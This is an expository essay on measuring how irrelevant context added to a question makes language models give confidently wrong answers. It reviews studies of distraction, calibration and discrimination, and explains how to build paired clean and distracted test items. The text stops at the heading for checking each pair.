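# Measuring confidently wrong answers caused by added irrelevant context

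## Irrelevant context, confidence and confidently wrong answers

Language models sometimes answer a question correctly on its own but get it wrong when irrelevant text is added. For example, the answer to "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils. How many pencils?" is 96. It is still 96 if the sentence "Last week the owner put up five new shelves" is inserted before the question. A model that answers 96 to the first version and 101 to the second has presumably added the five shelves to the 96 pencils.

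A paired item is two versions of one question with the same correct answer. The sentence about the shelves is irrelevant context, meaning text that neither changes the correct answer nor supports a wrong one. (A sentence like "the owner counted 101 pencils" would support a wrong answer, so it would test how easily the model accepts a false claim.) An experiment gives a model many paired items. The versions without the added text form the clean arm, and the versions with it form the distracted arm.

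Suppose the model also reports its confidence in each answer. If it wrongly answers 101, a confidence of 55% would give readers a reason to doubt it, but a confidence of 97%, the same as it reported for 96, would not. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer with confidence at or above a threshold fixed in advance.

### Where the irrelevant text comes from

Outside a test, nobody slips shelves into a question about pencils. The extra text gets in because of how people build systems around models.

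Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in front of the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Because search is imperfect, these systems pass on several top-ranked passages rather than only the best one, according to *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025). Some of the passages will be useless for the question, and a better search engine does not obviously help. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to decline if the passage held no answer. They measured how distracting a passage was by the probability that a model would answer anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and re-sorting the results, which improves search overall, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting.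 Their explanation is that a passage the search engine wrongly ranks as relevant is also likely to mislead the model. A good deal of real irrelevant text therefore looks much more like an answer than the five shelves do.

Long conversations are another source of irrelevant context, because a chat system normally sends the whole conversation so far with each new message. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the turns of real conversations. It classified 36.4% of the user's turns as needing nothing beyond the message itself, which makes the earlier conversation mostly irrelevant to those turns. In one case, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data into a few dimensions, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a distance setting from the old code into the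 new code, where it was a bug. Without the old code, the model got it right. Even polite clarification seems to lower accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), neutral exchanges that changed neither the task nor the reference answer lowered mean accuracy across eight models by 4.43 percentage points, on top of a much larger loss from spreading the task over several turns.

Agents are models that work through a task by calling tools, for example to run a command or open a file. The output of each call joins the text that the model reads at every later step. Tool output makes up the largest share of that text in the real user sessions that *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents went on to use 27% of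 the tokens in tool output (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text). The agents used nothing from 36% of the outputs, though the software around the model kept all of them until the run ended. Park and colleagues counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a number or a file path. A line that only ruled something out would therefore count as unused, so the truly irrelevant share is probably somewhat below 73%.

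Some of the context is plainly junk, however. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports that nearly all of the 100 coding agent runs it inspected began by listing every file in the project, including cache files. Building the software could then add a message for every directory that the build program entered or left. A bug fix is unlikely to depend on the cache file names or the directory messages, but the model reads them before it answers.

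### What a confident error costs

A company that uses a model to read invoices or answer customers will not want to check every answer by hand. It could instead act on any answer with a confidence of 90% or more and send the rest to a person. If the model answers 101 with 55% confidence, a person multiplies 12 by 8 and corrects the mistake in a minute. If it gives the same wrong answer with 97% confidence, the answer goes straight into the stock records.

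Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the choice as one between acting, verifying and deferring. They also point out that the stakes depend on whether someone can catch the model's mistakes, as a programmer can when reviewing a coding assistant's suggestions but nobody can in an unattended workflow. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, compares the share of answers that a system could automate with several other properties, across 11 data sources and three model sizes. That share had a rank correlation of 0.91 with raw accuracy (1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely) and 0.98 with how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The correlation with accuracy corrected for lucky guessing was 0.97, so accuracy matters too, but a system that acts on confidence needs that confidence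 to rank answers well.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) points out that financial analysts are accountable for the memos they sign, even when a model found the figures, so a person bears the consequences of the model's confident errors. Sánchez gave six leading models questions about an invented set of finance and insurance documents, once with only the documents they needed and once with the full folder, including irrelevant documents. With the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a numeric confidence had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

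That number fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring, because the original grader had marked some correct answers wrong, which made them look like confident errors. The test also had only 41 questions, and the full folder made the evidence harder to find, which is a different problem from having to ignore a stray sentence. Still, confident errors remained numerous under every scoring that Sánchez tried.

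### Calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer and read as the probability that the answer is correct, so 0.9 means "90% sure". The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write it down.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If nine in ten of the answers a model gave at about 90% confidence are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only six in ten are right, it is overconfident. Discrimination is whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the numbers are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes calibration as whether the system is correct when it is confident, and discrimination as whether its confidence can separate success from failure.

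A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated because 70% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes. Any threshold up to 0.70 accepts all 30, and any higher threshold sends all 100 answers to a person.

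Model B assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, so a threshold of 0.97 would catch every mistake. But it is very poorly calibrated, since none of its answers at 95% confidence is right and its average confidence is about 98% against an accuracy of 70%. An operator who trusted these confidence values and set the threshold at 0.9 would accept all 30 wrong answers.

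Model B is easier to fix than model A. With enough graded answers, an operator can learn that model B's answers are wrong when its confidence is 0.95 and adjust the threshold, but no adjustment can make model A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The fix works only while the scores behave as they did when the operator studied them. Suppose irrelevant text raises the confidence of model B's wrong answers from 0.95 to 0.98. Accuracy is unchanged, and discrimination is still perfect because the wrong answers still rank below every right answer, but all 30 wrong answers now clear the threshold of 0.97.

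Real confidence scores shift with conditions. *Zuse* found that models were overconfident on a multilingual knowledge test and a Norwegian quiz but underconfident on grammar, and it recommends recalibrating for each new task. A few irrelevant paragraphs may not have the same effect as a new task, but good calibration on the original questions doesn't guarantee good calibration when irrelevant context is added.

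Real models can also improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and asked each to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling, discrimination had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, discrimination had mostly improved.

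### From accuracy to the link between confidence and correctness

Research on irrelevant context began by measuring accuracy and still mostly does. In 2023 Shi and colleagues built a test set, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), by adding irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24, and the added sentence is about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. Models did far worse when problems included such sentences. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information.

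Later work made the distractions harder to spot. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that GSM-IC drew its sentences from templates about things like height or shoe size, which a model could learn to skip. They had language models write distractions that fit the story. In one problem, Albert eats two large pizzas and two small ones, and the distraction is the number of slices in a medium pizza. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built synthetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that these affected both the model's choice of reasoning path and its arithmetic. This is more detailed than a single score, but it still measures correctness rather than confidence. Confidence may have been left out partly for convenience,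 since arithmetic problems come with an answer key and collecting confidence takes an extra step.

Overall accuracy may reveal little about how irrelevant context affects newer models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of made-up words before benchmark questions, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Individual answers still changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the answers were correct but did not address how confident the model was in them.

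The question is how adding only irrelevant text changes the relationship between a model's confidence and its correctness. The model, the questions and the correct answers stay the same.

Distraction can make models less confident. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), confidence, as measured by entropy, fell as the number of distracting passages rose from zero to ten. Entropy is higher, and confidence lower, when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The passages were chosen to resemble relevant ones, so the five shelves might have less effect. Amiraz and colleagues found that the probability that the small model Llama-3.1-8B would answer rather than decline was usually close to zero or one, which they read as a tendency toward high confidence even when wrong. The two results need not conflict, because a model can be nearly certain to answer without being confident that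 its answer is right.

A fall in average confidence would not rule out confidently wrong answers. If accuracy drops by ten points and average confidence by three, the model is less confident but more overconfident. Lower confidence also protects users only if it occurs on the wrong answers. If a model becomes a little less sure of the correct answer, 96, and stays just as sure of the wrong answer, 101, its average confidence falls, but the shop still records the wrong number of pencils.

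## What a fall in accuracy leaves out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 paired items and gives each answer a confidence score of 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55. The invented results below show right answers / wrong answers for the clean arm and two possible versions of the distracted arm.

| Confidence | Clean arm | Distracted arm, hesitant case | Distracted arm, confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 570 / 30 | 475 / 25 | 590 / 90 |
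| 0.75 | 190 / 60 | 190 / 60 | 130 / 70 |
| 0.55 | 80 / 70 | 115 / 135 | 60 / 60 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| Mean confidence | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.862 |

In the clean arm, accuracy and mean confidence match. Adding irrelevant context reduces the number of right answers by 60 in both cases. In the hesitant case, the model gives 100 fewer answers at 0.95 confidence, and its mean confidence falls to 0.80. In the confident case, it gives 80 more answers at 0.95, so its mean confidence rises while its accuracy falls. A company that acts on every answer at 0.95 without checking would act on 30 wrong answers in the clean arm, 25 in the hesitant case and 90 in the confident case.

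If you know only that accuracy fell from 84% to 78%, you can't tell which of these happened. A robustness score based on accuracy doesn't help either. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions, such as reworded instructions, by its ordinary accuracy, and cap the result at 1. Both cases would score 0.93, although they differ in calibration and discrimination.

Image classifiers show similar patterns. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rotated and shifted pictures of handwritten digits by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell under every method they tried, and the methods were hard to tell apart by accuracy alone. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth, differed clearly. One method was the least accurate on ordinary digits, but on distorted ones it was less confident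 than the others and much less often confidently wrong.

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), classifiers had to recognize familiar categories from subtypes missing from their training. On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. This result lies between the two invented cases because confidence fell, but not nearly enough. Both studies show that accuracy and confidence can change by different amounts, but neither used irrelevant text, so they don't show that it causes this difference.

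### Flips that cancel out

The invented table also doesn't show which questions changed. The six-point fall could mean that 60 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. It could also mean that 110 got worse and 50 got better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give a formula that separates the number of flips from their direction. If V answers out of N flip, and a fraction f of those flips are improvements, then

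new accuracy = old accuracy + V × (2f − 1) / N.

If 50 of 160 flips are improvements, f is 0.3125 and accuracy falls by 0.06. If exactly half the flips are improvements, accuracy stays the same no matter how many answers flip.

Nikolić and colleagues compared compressed language models with the originals. The term "flips" comes from an earlier paper on the same problem, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less but could change 5% or more of the answers. The balance between flips from wrong to right and flips from right to wrong is a little surprising. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Perhaps many of the flips are on questions where the original model gave similar probabilities to the right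 option and one wrong one.

The flips that Zhang and colleagues found with irrelevant context also largely canceled out. Their made-up words had three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju", and filled ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions, also multiple-choice
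- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard open-ended questions
- SimpleQA, short questions about facts

Zhang and colleagues used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other datasets. Eight models answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice with each of the ten texts. Six of the models did no separate reasoning before answering, and the other two used their lowest reasoning setting.

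The repeated attempts give every question a success rate. Let sᵢ₀ be the success rate on question i without added text, and let sᵢⱼ be the success rate with text j. The change on question i, written Δᵢ, is the average of sᵢⱼ over the ten texts, minus sᵢ₀. Zhang and colleagues combine these changes in three ways:

- **Accuracy change** is the average of Δᵢ over all questions.
- **Instability** is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction.
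- **Worst-tail Degradation** is the average loss on the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ.

Suppose one question falls from 16 right answers out of 20 to 10, and another rises from 6 to 12. The changes are −0.30 and +0.30, so average accuracy doesn't change, but the Instability is 0.30.

The table gives the accuracy change, then the Worst-tail Degradation, both in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the second number by subtracting the loss that chance alone would produce.

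| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 20.7 |
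| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 34.4 |

GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro overall, but 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same benchmark didn't change, yet its worst-affected tenth lost 19.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA when given nonsense as added context, while its worst-affected tenth lost 21.5. Instability ranged from 0.8 to 13.6 points. Some of the low instability scores mean little. GPT-4.1 looks stable on Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, but it got only 3.8% of those questions right to begin with, so it had few right answers to lose.

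GPT-5.4 answered 22 / 2 + 9 correctly on its own but incorrectly when made-up words were placed in front of it. Both responses began with the wrong option, 19. Without the added words, the model then worked out 20 and corrected itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another answer changed from wrong to right. The question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, and GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the added nonsense and E, the correct answer, with it. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify GPT-5.4's errors on the most affected MMLU-Pro questions, and it classified 62% of the newly introduced errors as slips in calculation.

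### Which answers change

On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. The tenth of questions worst affected in one model overlapped with the worst-affected tenth in another only slightly more than chance would predict. Random noise can't explain this, because each model's pattern was repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's attempts into two halves, the changes in one half had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to which answers another model will lose, so testers can't find one set of fragile questions to watch in every model.

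The form of the irrelevant text matters too. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, and they affected some of the same questions as the made-up words. Even ten tokens of made-up words had an effect, and the worst-tail loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but leveled off after 100 for GPT-5.5. Longer texts also affected different questions than shorter ones did. GPT-5.4's changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000.

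Reasoning before answering helped a good deal. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both Instability and the worst-tail loss. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail loss from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. Raising effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tail loss further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

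Training can make a model more accurate and less stable at the same time. OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, became less stable as it learned. Fine-tuning it on example responses then barely changed its accuracy but made it much less stable. The average change caused by irrelevant text can hide this instability. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on the older MMLU benchmark from 58.5% to 78.5%. The average change shrank from −0.5 points to −0.1, but the worst-tail loss rose from 24.5 points to 40.7.

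Zhang and colleagues measured correctness but not confidence. They did calculate a form of uncertainty for each question without added text, s × (1 − s), where s is the success rate. It is highest when the model is right half the time. It had a modest correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change after text was added, and almost none with the direction. An operator could not use it as a confidence score, because it requires an answer key and gives a model that is wrong on every attempt an uncertainty of zero.

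Nikolić and colleagues found something similar in compressed models. They measured how far each compressed model's word probabilities had moved from the original's. Among models that stayed close to the original, this distance predicted how many answers flipped, but it poorly predicted whether the flips were good or bad.

The confidence of the answers that flip could matter a great deal. In the clean arm of the invented table, suppose that 50 right answers at 0.95 become wrong and 50 wrong answers at 0.55 become right, with no change in confidence. Accuracy stays at 84% and mean confidence at 0.84, but the number of wrong answers at 0.95 rises from 30 to 80.

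### What confidence should do

An experimenter has to decide how irrelevant text should affect confidence before calling a change in confidence a failure. One possible standard is invariance, which means that irrelevant text should not change confidence. Another is tracking, which means that confidence should fall if accuracy falls.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, argue for invariance in systems that answer from retrieved passages. Adding an irrelevant passage should leave the model's answer and confidence about the same, because the passage carries no information about the question. They proposed this rule after seeing average confidence rise when they added unhelpful passages alongside one that contained the answer. They also say that training should teach models to lower their confidence when they meet irrelevant evidence, which is compatible with invariance if the aim is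 to bring inflated confidence back down to where it would have been without the passages.

Ovadia and colleagues reasoned that as images become more distorted, accuracy will fall and uncertainty should ideally rise, so that people who use the predictions can take account of it. The case for this is especially clear with distorted images because a 6 that has been turned far enough really could be a 9. Irrelevant text doesn't make a question ambiguous in that way. Mentioning five new shelves doesn't change the number of pencils, so a perfect reasoner would have no reason to be less sure. But a model that makes more mistakes when the question mentions shelves should be less confident in its answers to such questions.

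*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives the most detailed rules, with five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document. Under one axiom, uncertainty should stay about the same (invariance) when the document is unrelated, but only if the answer also stays the same.

Another axiom requires uncertainty to rise when a right answer becomes wrong. As worded, it applies only when the document supports the right answer, so it doesn't cover irrelevant text. But Soudani and colleagues derive it from a broader assumption, that a wrong answer should always have higher uncertainty than a right one, whatever the two inputs were. That assumption does cover right answers that become wrong when irrelevant text is added. Taken literally, it requires a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly,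 which is a very high standard. The axioms don't specify how uncertainty should change when irrelevant text replaces one wrong answer with another.

Soudani and colleagues tested the axiom on unrelated documents by giving two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, a randomly chosen document with each question. None of the seven uncertainty measures they used satisfied the axiom throughout, and the errors went in both directions. Among answers that stayed the same, one entropy measure rose from 0.87 to 1.16 for Llama 2 on trivia questions, but fell from 2.23 to 1.78 for Mistral on real search queries.

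The answers that changed may be a bigger problem than those that stayed the same. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, a second entropy measure for Llama 2 rose from 3.90 to 4.32 when the answer stayed the same, but fell from 4.86 to 4.37 across all answers. The fall must have come from questions where an irrelevant document changed the answer, which means the model became more certain on those questions.

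The random document may not be the whole cause of this worrying pattern. Only the prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. Shorter answers vary less, which could lower entropy by itself. Some of the new answers could also be refusals, and a model that repeatedly replies that the document doesn't contain the answer would look very certain.

### When the two standards conflict

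If irrelevant text changes no answers, invariance and tracking both require confidence to stay the same, but they conflict once accuracy falls. In the invented table, invariance would keep mean confidence at 0.84, leaving the model overconfident by six points, while tracking would lower it to 0.78. The hesitant case, at 0.80, violates invariance but nearly satisfies tracking, and the confident case fails both.

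The rules of Soudani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which confidence stays the same on unchanged answers and falls on those that have become wrong. This can't quite satisfy tracking. Suppose that 60 answers go from right to wrong and nothing else changes. For mean confidence to fall from 0.84 to 0.78, the confidence scores must fall by a total of 60. Even if all 60 answers started at 0.95 and dropped to zero, the total would fall by only 57. The model would also need to identify exactly which 60 answers were wrong, and if it could do that, it could presumably have avoided giving them.

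A real model probably can't identify which of its answers the irrelevant text has made wrong. It could still keep its confidence in line with its accuracy by being slightly less confident in every answer when the context is cluttered. That would violate invariance on hundreds of answers the text hadn't affected, and a company using a confidence threshold would check more right answers by hand, but this would be better than acting on 90 wrong ones.

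The standards can also conflict when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 84%, and irrelevant text lowers its mean confidence to 0.84 without affecting any answers. The drop violates invariance because the text has no bearing on the question, but it also happens to make the model's mean confidence match its accuracy.

The fall in confidence in *Lost in the Noise* violates invariance, but whether it satisfies tracking depends on how far accuracy fell. An experimenter can use the same data to check invariance, by comparing confidence between the two arms on items whose answers stayed the same, and tracking, by comparing confidence with accuracy across the whole distracted arm.

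## Building pairs of clean and distracted questions

An experimenter can attribute a change in confidence to irrelevant text only if nothing else differs between the clean and distracted versions of a question. An added sentence can change the correct answer, it always makes the input longer, and it may separate facts that the model has to combine. The steps, in order, are to choose the questions, write or collect the added text, check each pair, add control versions, fix the prompt and settings, and run every version.

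### Choosing the questions

Each question needs an answer that is easy to mark, such as a number, a letter or a short fact. Marking mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test, because a right answer marked wrong can look like a confident error, as happened in Sánchez's test. Even short facts can be hard to mark, because "NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It agreed well with human markers on a small sample, but when smaller models did the marking, they often made mistakes.

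The questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) used true-or-false questions that combined two invented facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. Models couldn't answer from memory because the facts were invented, but they usually got the short versions right. This suits a test of accuracy, since accuracy has plenty of room to fall. A test of confidence also needs a fair number of wrong answers to the clean questions, so that the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers can be compared.

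The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to count cases where the model doesn't answer. Levy and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong and found that models gave no answer more often as the input grew. A company would rather get "I don't know" than a wrong number with 97% confidence, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

### What counts as irrelevant

Added text belongs in the test if it meets three conditions:

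- The correct answer stays the same.
- Everything needed to find the answer is still there.
- The text does not assert or suggest a wrong answer.

The five new shelves meet all three, but adding "two of the boxes are empty" would change the answer. If the software cuts the input to a maximum length, adding a long passage can cause it to drop a needed part of the question.

Several studies use "distractor" for text that fails this rule. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence in an answer according to how much distractors change the answer and its confidence. On average, this cut expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 23% to 7%. Some of the distractors begin "Wikipedia claims the answer is" and continue with an option the model didn't choose. Others ask whether the answer could be a different option, or insert a misleading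 comment into the question. In one task, the model must judge whether a sentence contradicts a premise, and the distractor adds "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the sentence.

These distractors can also point to the correct answer, because Jawad and Caragea build them around every option that the model didn't choose. If the model's first answer to a three-option question is wrong, half of the distractors name the correct option. Jawad and Caragea want to know how easily a suggestion changes the answer, so this isn't a problem for them. In a test of irrelevant context, however, these distractors would mix misleading hints with correct ones.

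Chhikara's distractors are wrong answer options. Six models answered 4,326 short factual questions, once unaided and once with a list of four options that included the correct answer. With the list, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. The error also fell for the other five models. These results don't show that distraction improves calibration, because the list also gave the models the correct answer, and random guessing alone would get 25% right. The models had been very overconfident without the options, so the rise in accuracy probably closed much of the gap between confidence and accuracy by itself.

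Some text passes the rule but is still a poor choice. Kaiqi Yang and colleagues, who wrote the pizza problem, gave their model an example in which five friends share a restaurant bill and the restaurant adds $5 to bills over $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply and each friend still pays $5, but a reader has to add up the bill to know that. If a model gets this wrong, the cause may be the extra step rather than distraction. A useful test is whether a reader could cross out the added sentence before starting on the problem.

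### Kinds of added text

The table compares four kinds of added text, with an example of each for the question about 12 boxes of 8 pencils.

| Added text | Example | What it isolates | How natural it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | "brolut vamqed sipt" | The effect of extra tokens without meaning | Rare, apart from things like file hashes |
| Random web pages or book passages | A paragraph about sailing | The effect of ordinary prose on another subject | Similar to leftover conversation |
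| On-topic but useless sentences | "Last week the owner put up five new shelves" | Whether the model can tell which facts matter | Common in real documents |
| Generated distracting conditions | "A box of crayons holds 10 crayons" | Whether the model can leave out a number that would fit the calculation | Fairly natural, but chosen to be difficult |

Meaningless strings, such as the made-up words Zhang and colleagues used, are the safest choice because they can't change the answer. Random web pages are a little riskier because a page may happen to mention the answer to a factual question. They may also be more distracting than they look. Levy and colleagues found that, in most models, passages from unrelated books did more harm than paragraphs from other questions of the same type, though they had expected the book passages to be easier to ignore.

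On-topic sentences test something closer to what people mean by distraction. GSM-IC used them, and so did a later benchmark called GSM-PLUS. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that on GSM-PLUS they lowered accuracy even in larger, more advanced models. It is hard to write on-topic sentences that aren't obviously useless. Kaiqi Yang and colleagues give an example from another dataset in which a pet store sells some of its cats while the humidity rises from 50% to 70%, and few readers would think to use the humidity in a calculation about the cats.

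Their own method has a language model write the distracting condition, followed by four rounds of checks:

1. The condition must add a new number or a new relationship between quantities.
2. It must make the problem harder.
3. It must fit the story and concern things already in it, without words like "but" or "however".
4. It must not change the reasoning, start a new story or give away that it is useless, as "but he doesn't buy any" would.

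If a condition fails a check, the model gets an explanation and tries again. This produces much more natural problems than a template does. But language models do all the checking, so a condition that changes the answer could pass. The second check keeps only conditions that a model rates as difficult, so results on these problems would probably overstate the effect of ordinary irrelevant context.

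Minglai Yang and colleagues used a program to generate the synthetic problems in GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), which let them control the distractors precisely. The program first draws a graph with arrows from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. It then finds the chain of calculations that leads to the answer and adds quantities outside that chain. These may depend on quantities in the chain, but nothing in the chain depends on them, so they can't affect the answer.

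One GSM-DC problem asks how many meat markets a campus has. The campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion markets, so the answer is 16. The benchmark records it as 1, the remainder after dividing by 5, to keep the arithmetic small. One distractor is the number of T&T supermarkets on another campus. The other is the number of seafood supermarkets, which equals the sum of three quantities, including the number of meat markets. A model can calculate the number of seafood supermarkets unnecessarily, but that number can't change the answer. Guaranteeing this makes the text stilted, unlike anything a customer would write.

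Minglai Yang and colleagues tested six models with between one and fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination of distractors and solution length. On problems that needed five steps, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen. For Grok-3-Beta, it fell from 43% to 19%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. They suggest this is because the models learned a strict solution format from the worked examples in the prompt. The use of remainders may also have helped, because a wrong calculation has roughly a one in five chance of producing the right remainder. A study of confident errors should score final answers, because the confidence scores refer to them, but it should avoid questions where wrong working so often gives the right answer.

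Adding distractors raised the error rate more on longer problems. With m distractors, Grok-3-Beta's error rate grew roughly in proportion to m^0.11 on two-step problems and m^0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors multiplied the error rate by about 1.08 on the two-step problems and 1.40 on the five-step ones. A test that uses only one-step questions like the pencil problem could easily miss most of the effect. These comparisons start at one distractor, so anyone making paired items from GSM-DC would need to write a version of each problem without distractors.

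### Text that resembles the evidence

A distracting sentence can closely resemble the one that contains the answer. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid a sentence stating a secret code among 50 other sentences and asked a small model, Gemma-3-4B, for the code. The model was always right when the other sentences were generic filler. They then replaced some of the filler with near-copies of the key sentence that had a different number. Accuracy fell to 67% with one near-copy, 33% with two and 7% with five.

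Each point had only 15 trials, so one more right answer would have raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Ten right answers out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 85%. The overall drop in accuracy is still far too large to be due to chance.

Near-copies, however, break the inclusion rule because each one states a rival answer, and nothing in the text seems to show which code is real. A model that picked a code at random would be right 50% of the time with one near-copy, 33% with two and 17% with five. The observed results are about what random picking would give with 15 trials. The experiment may therefore show the effect of an ambiguous question rather than of distraction.

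Similar text that doesn't contradict the evidence did much less harm. When the other sentences gave a "backup code" in the same format, Gemma-3-4B was right every time. In a larger experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues supplied 300 records and asked for a fact about a fictional character, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 was always right when the other 299 records were about unrelated objects, but its accuracy fell to 89% when they described other characters in the same words as the correct record. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 97%, which could be chance.

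*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found the same contrast in five small models tested on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. The texts were full of sentences like "The secret code of the river is 4821." Accuracy was at least 97% when the other sentences gave codes only for other things, and between 25% and 52% when at least one gave a second code for the river. Experimenters can strengthen distractors by making them more like the evidence, but they should stop before the added text offers a second answer to the same question.

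### Checking each pair

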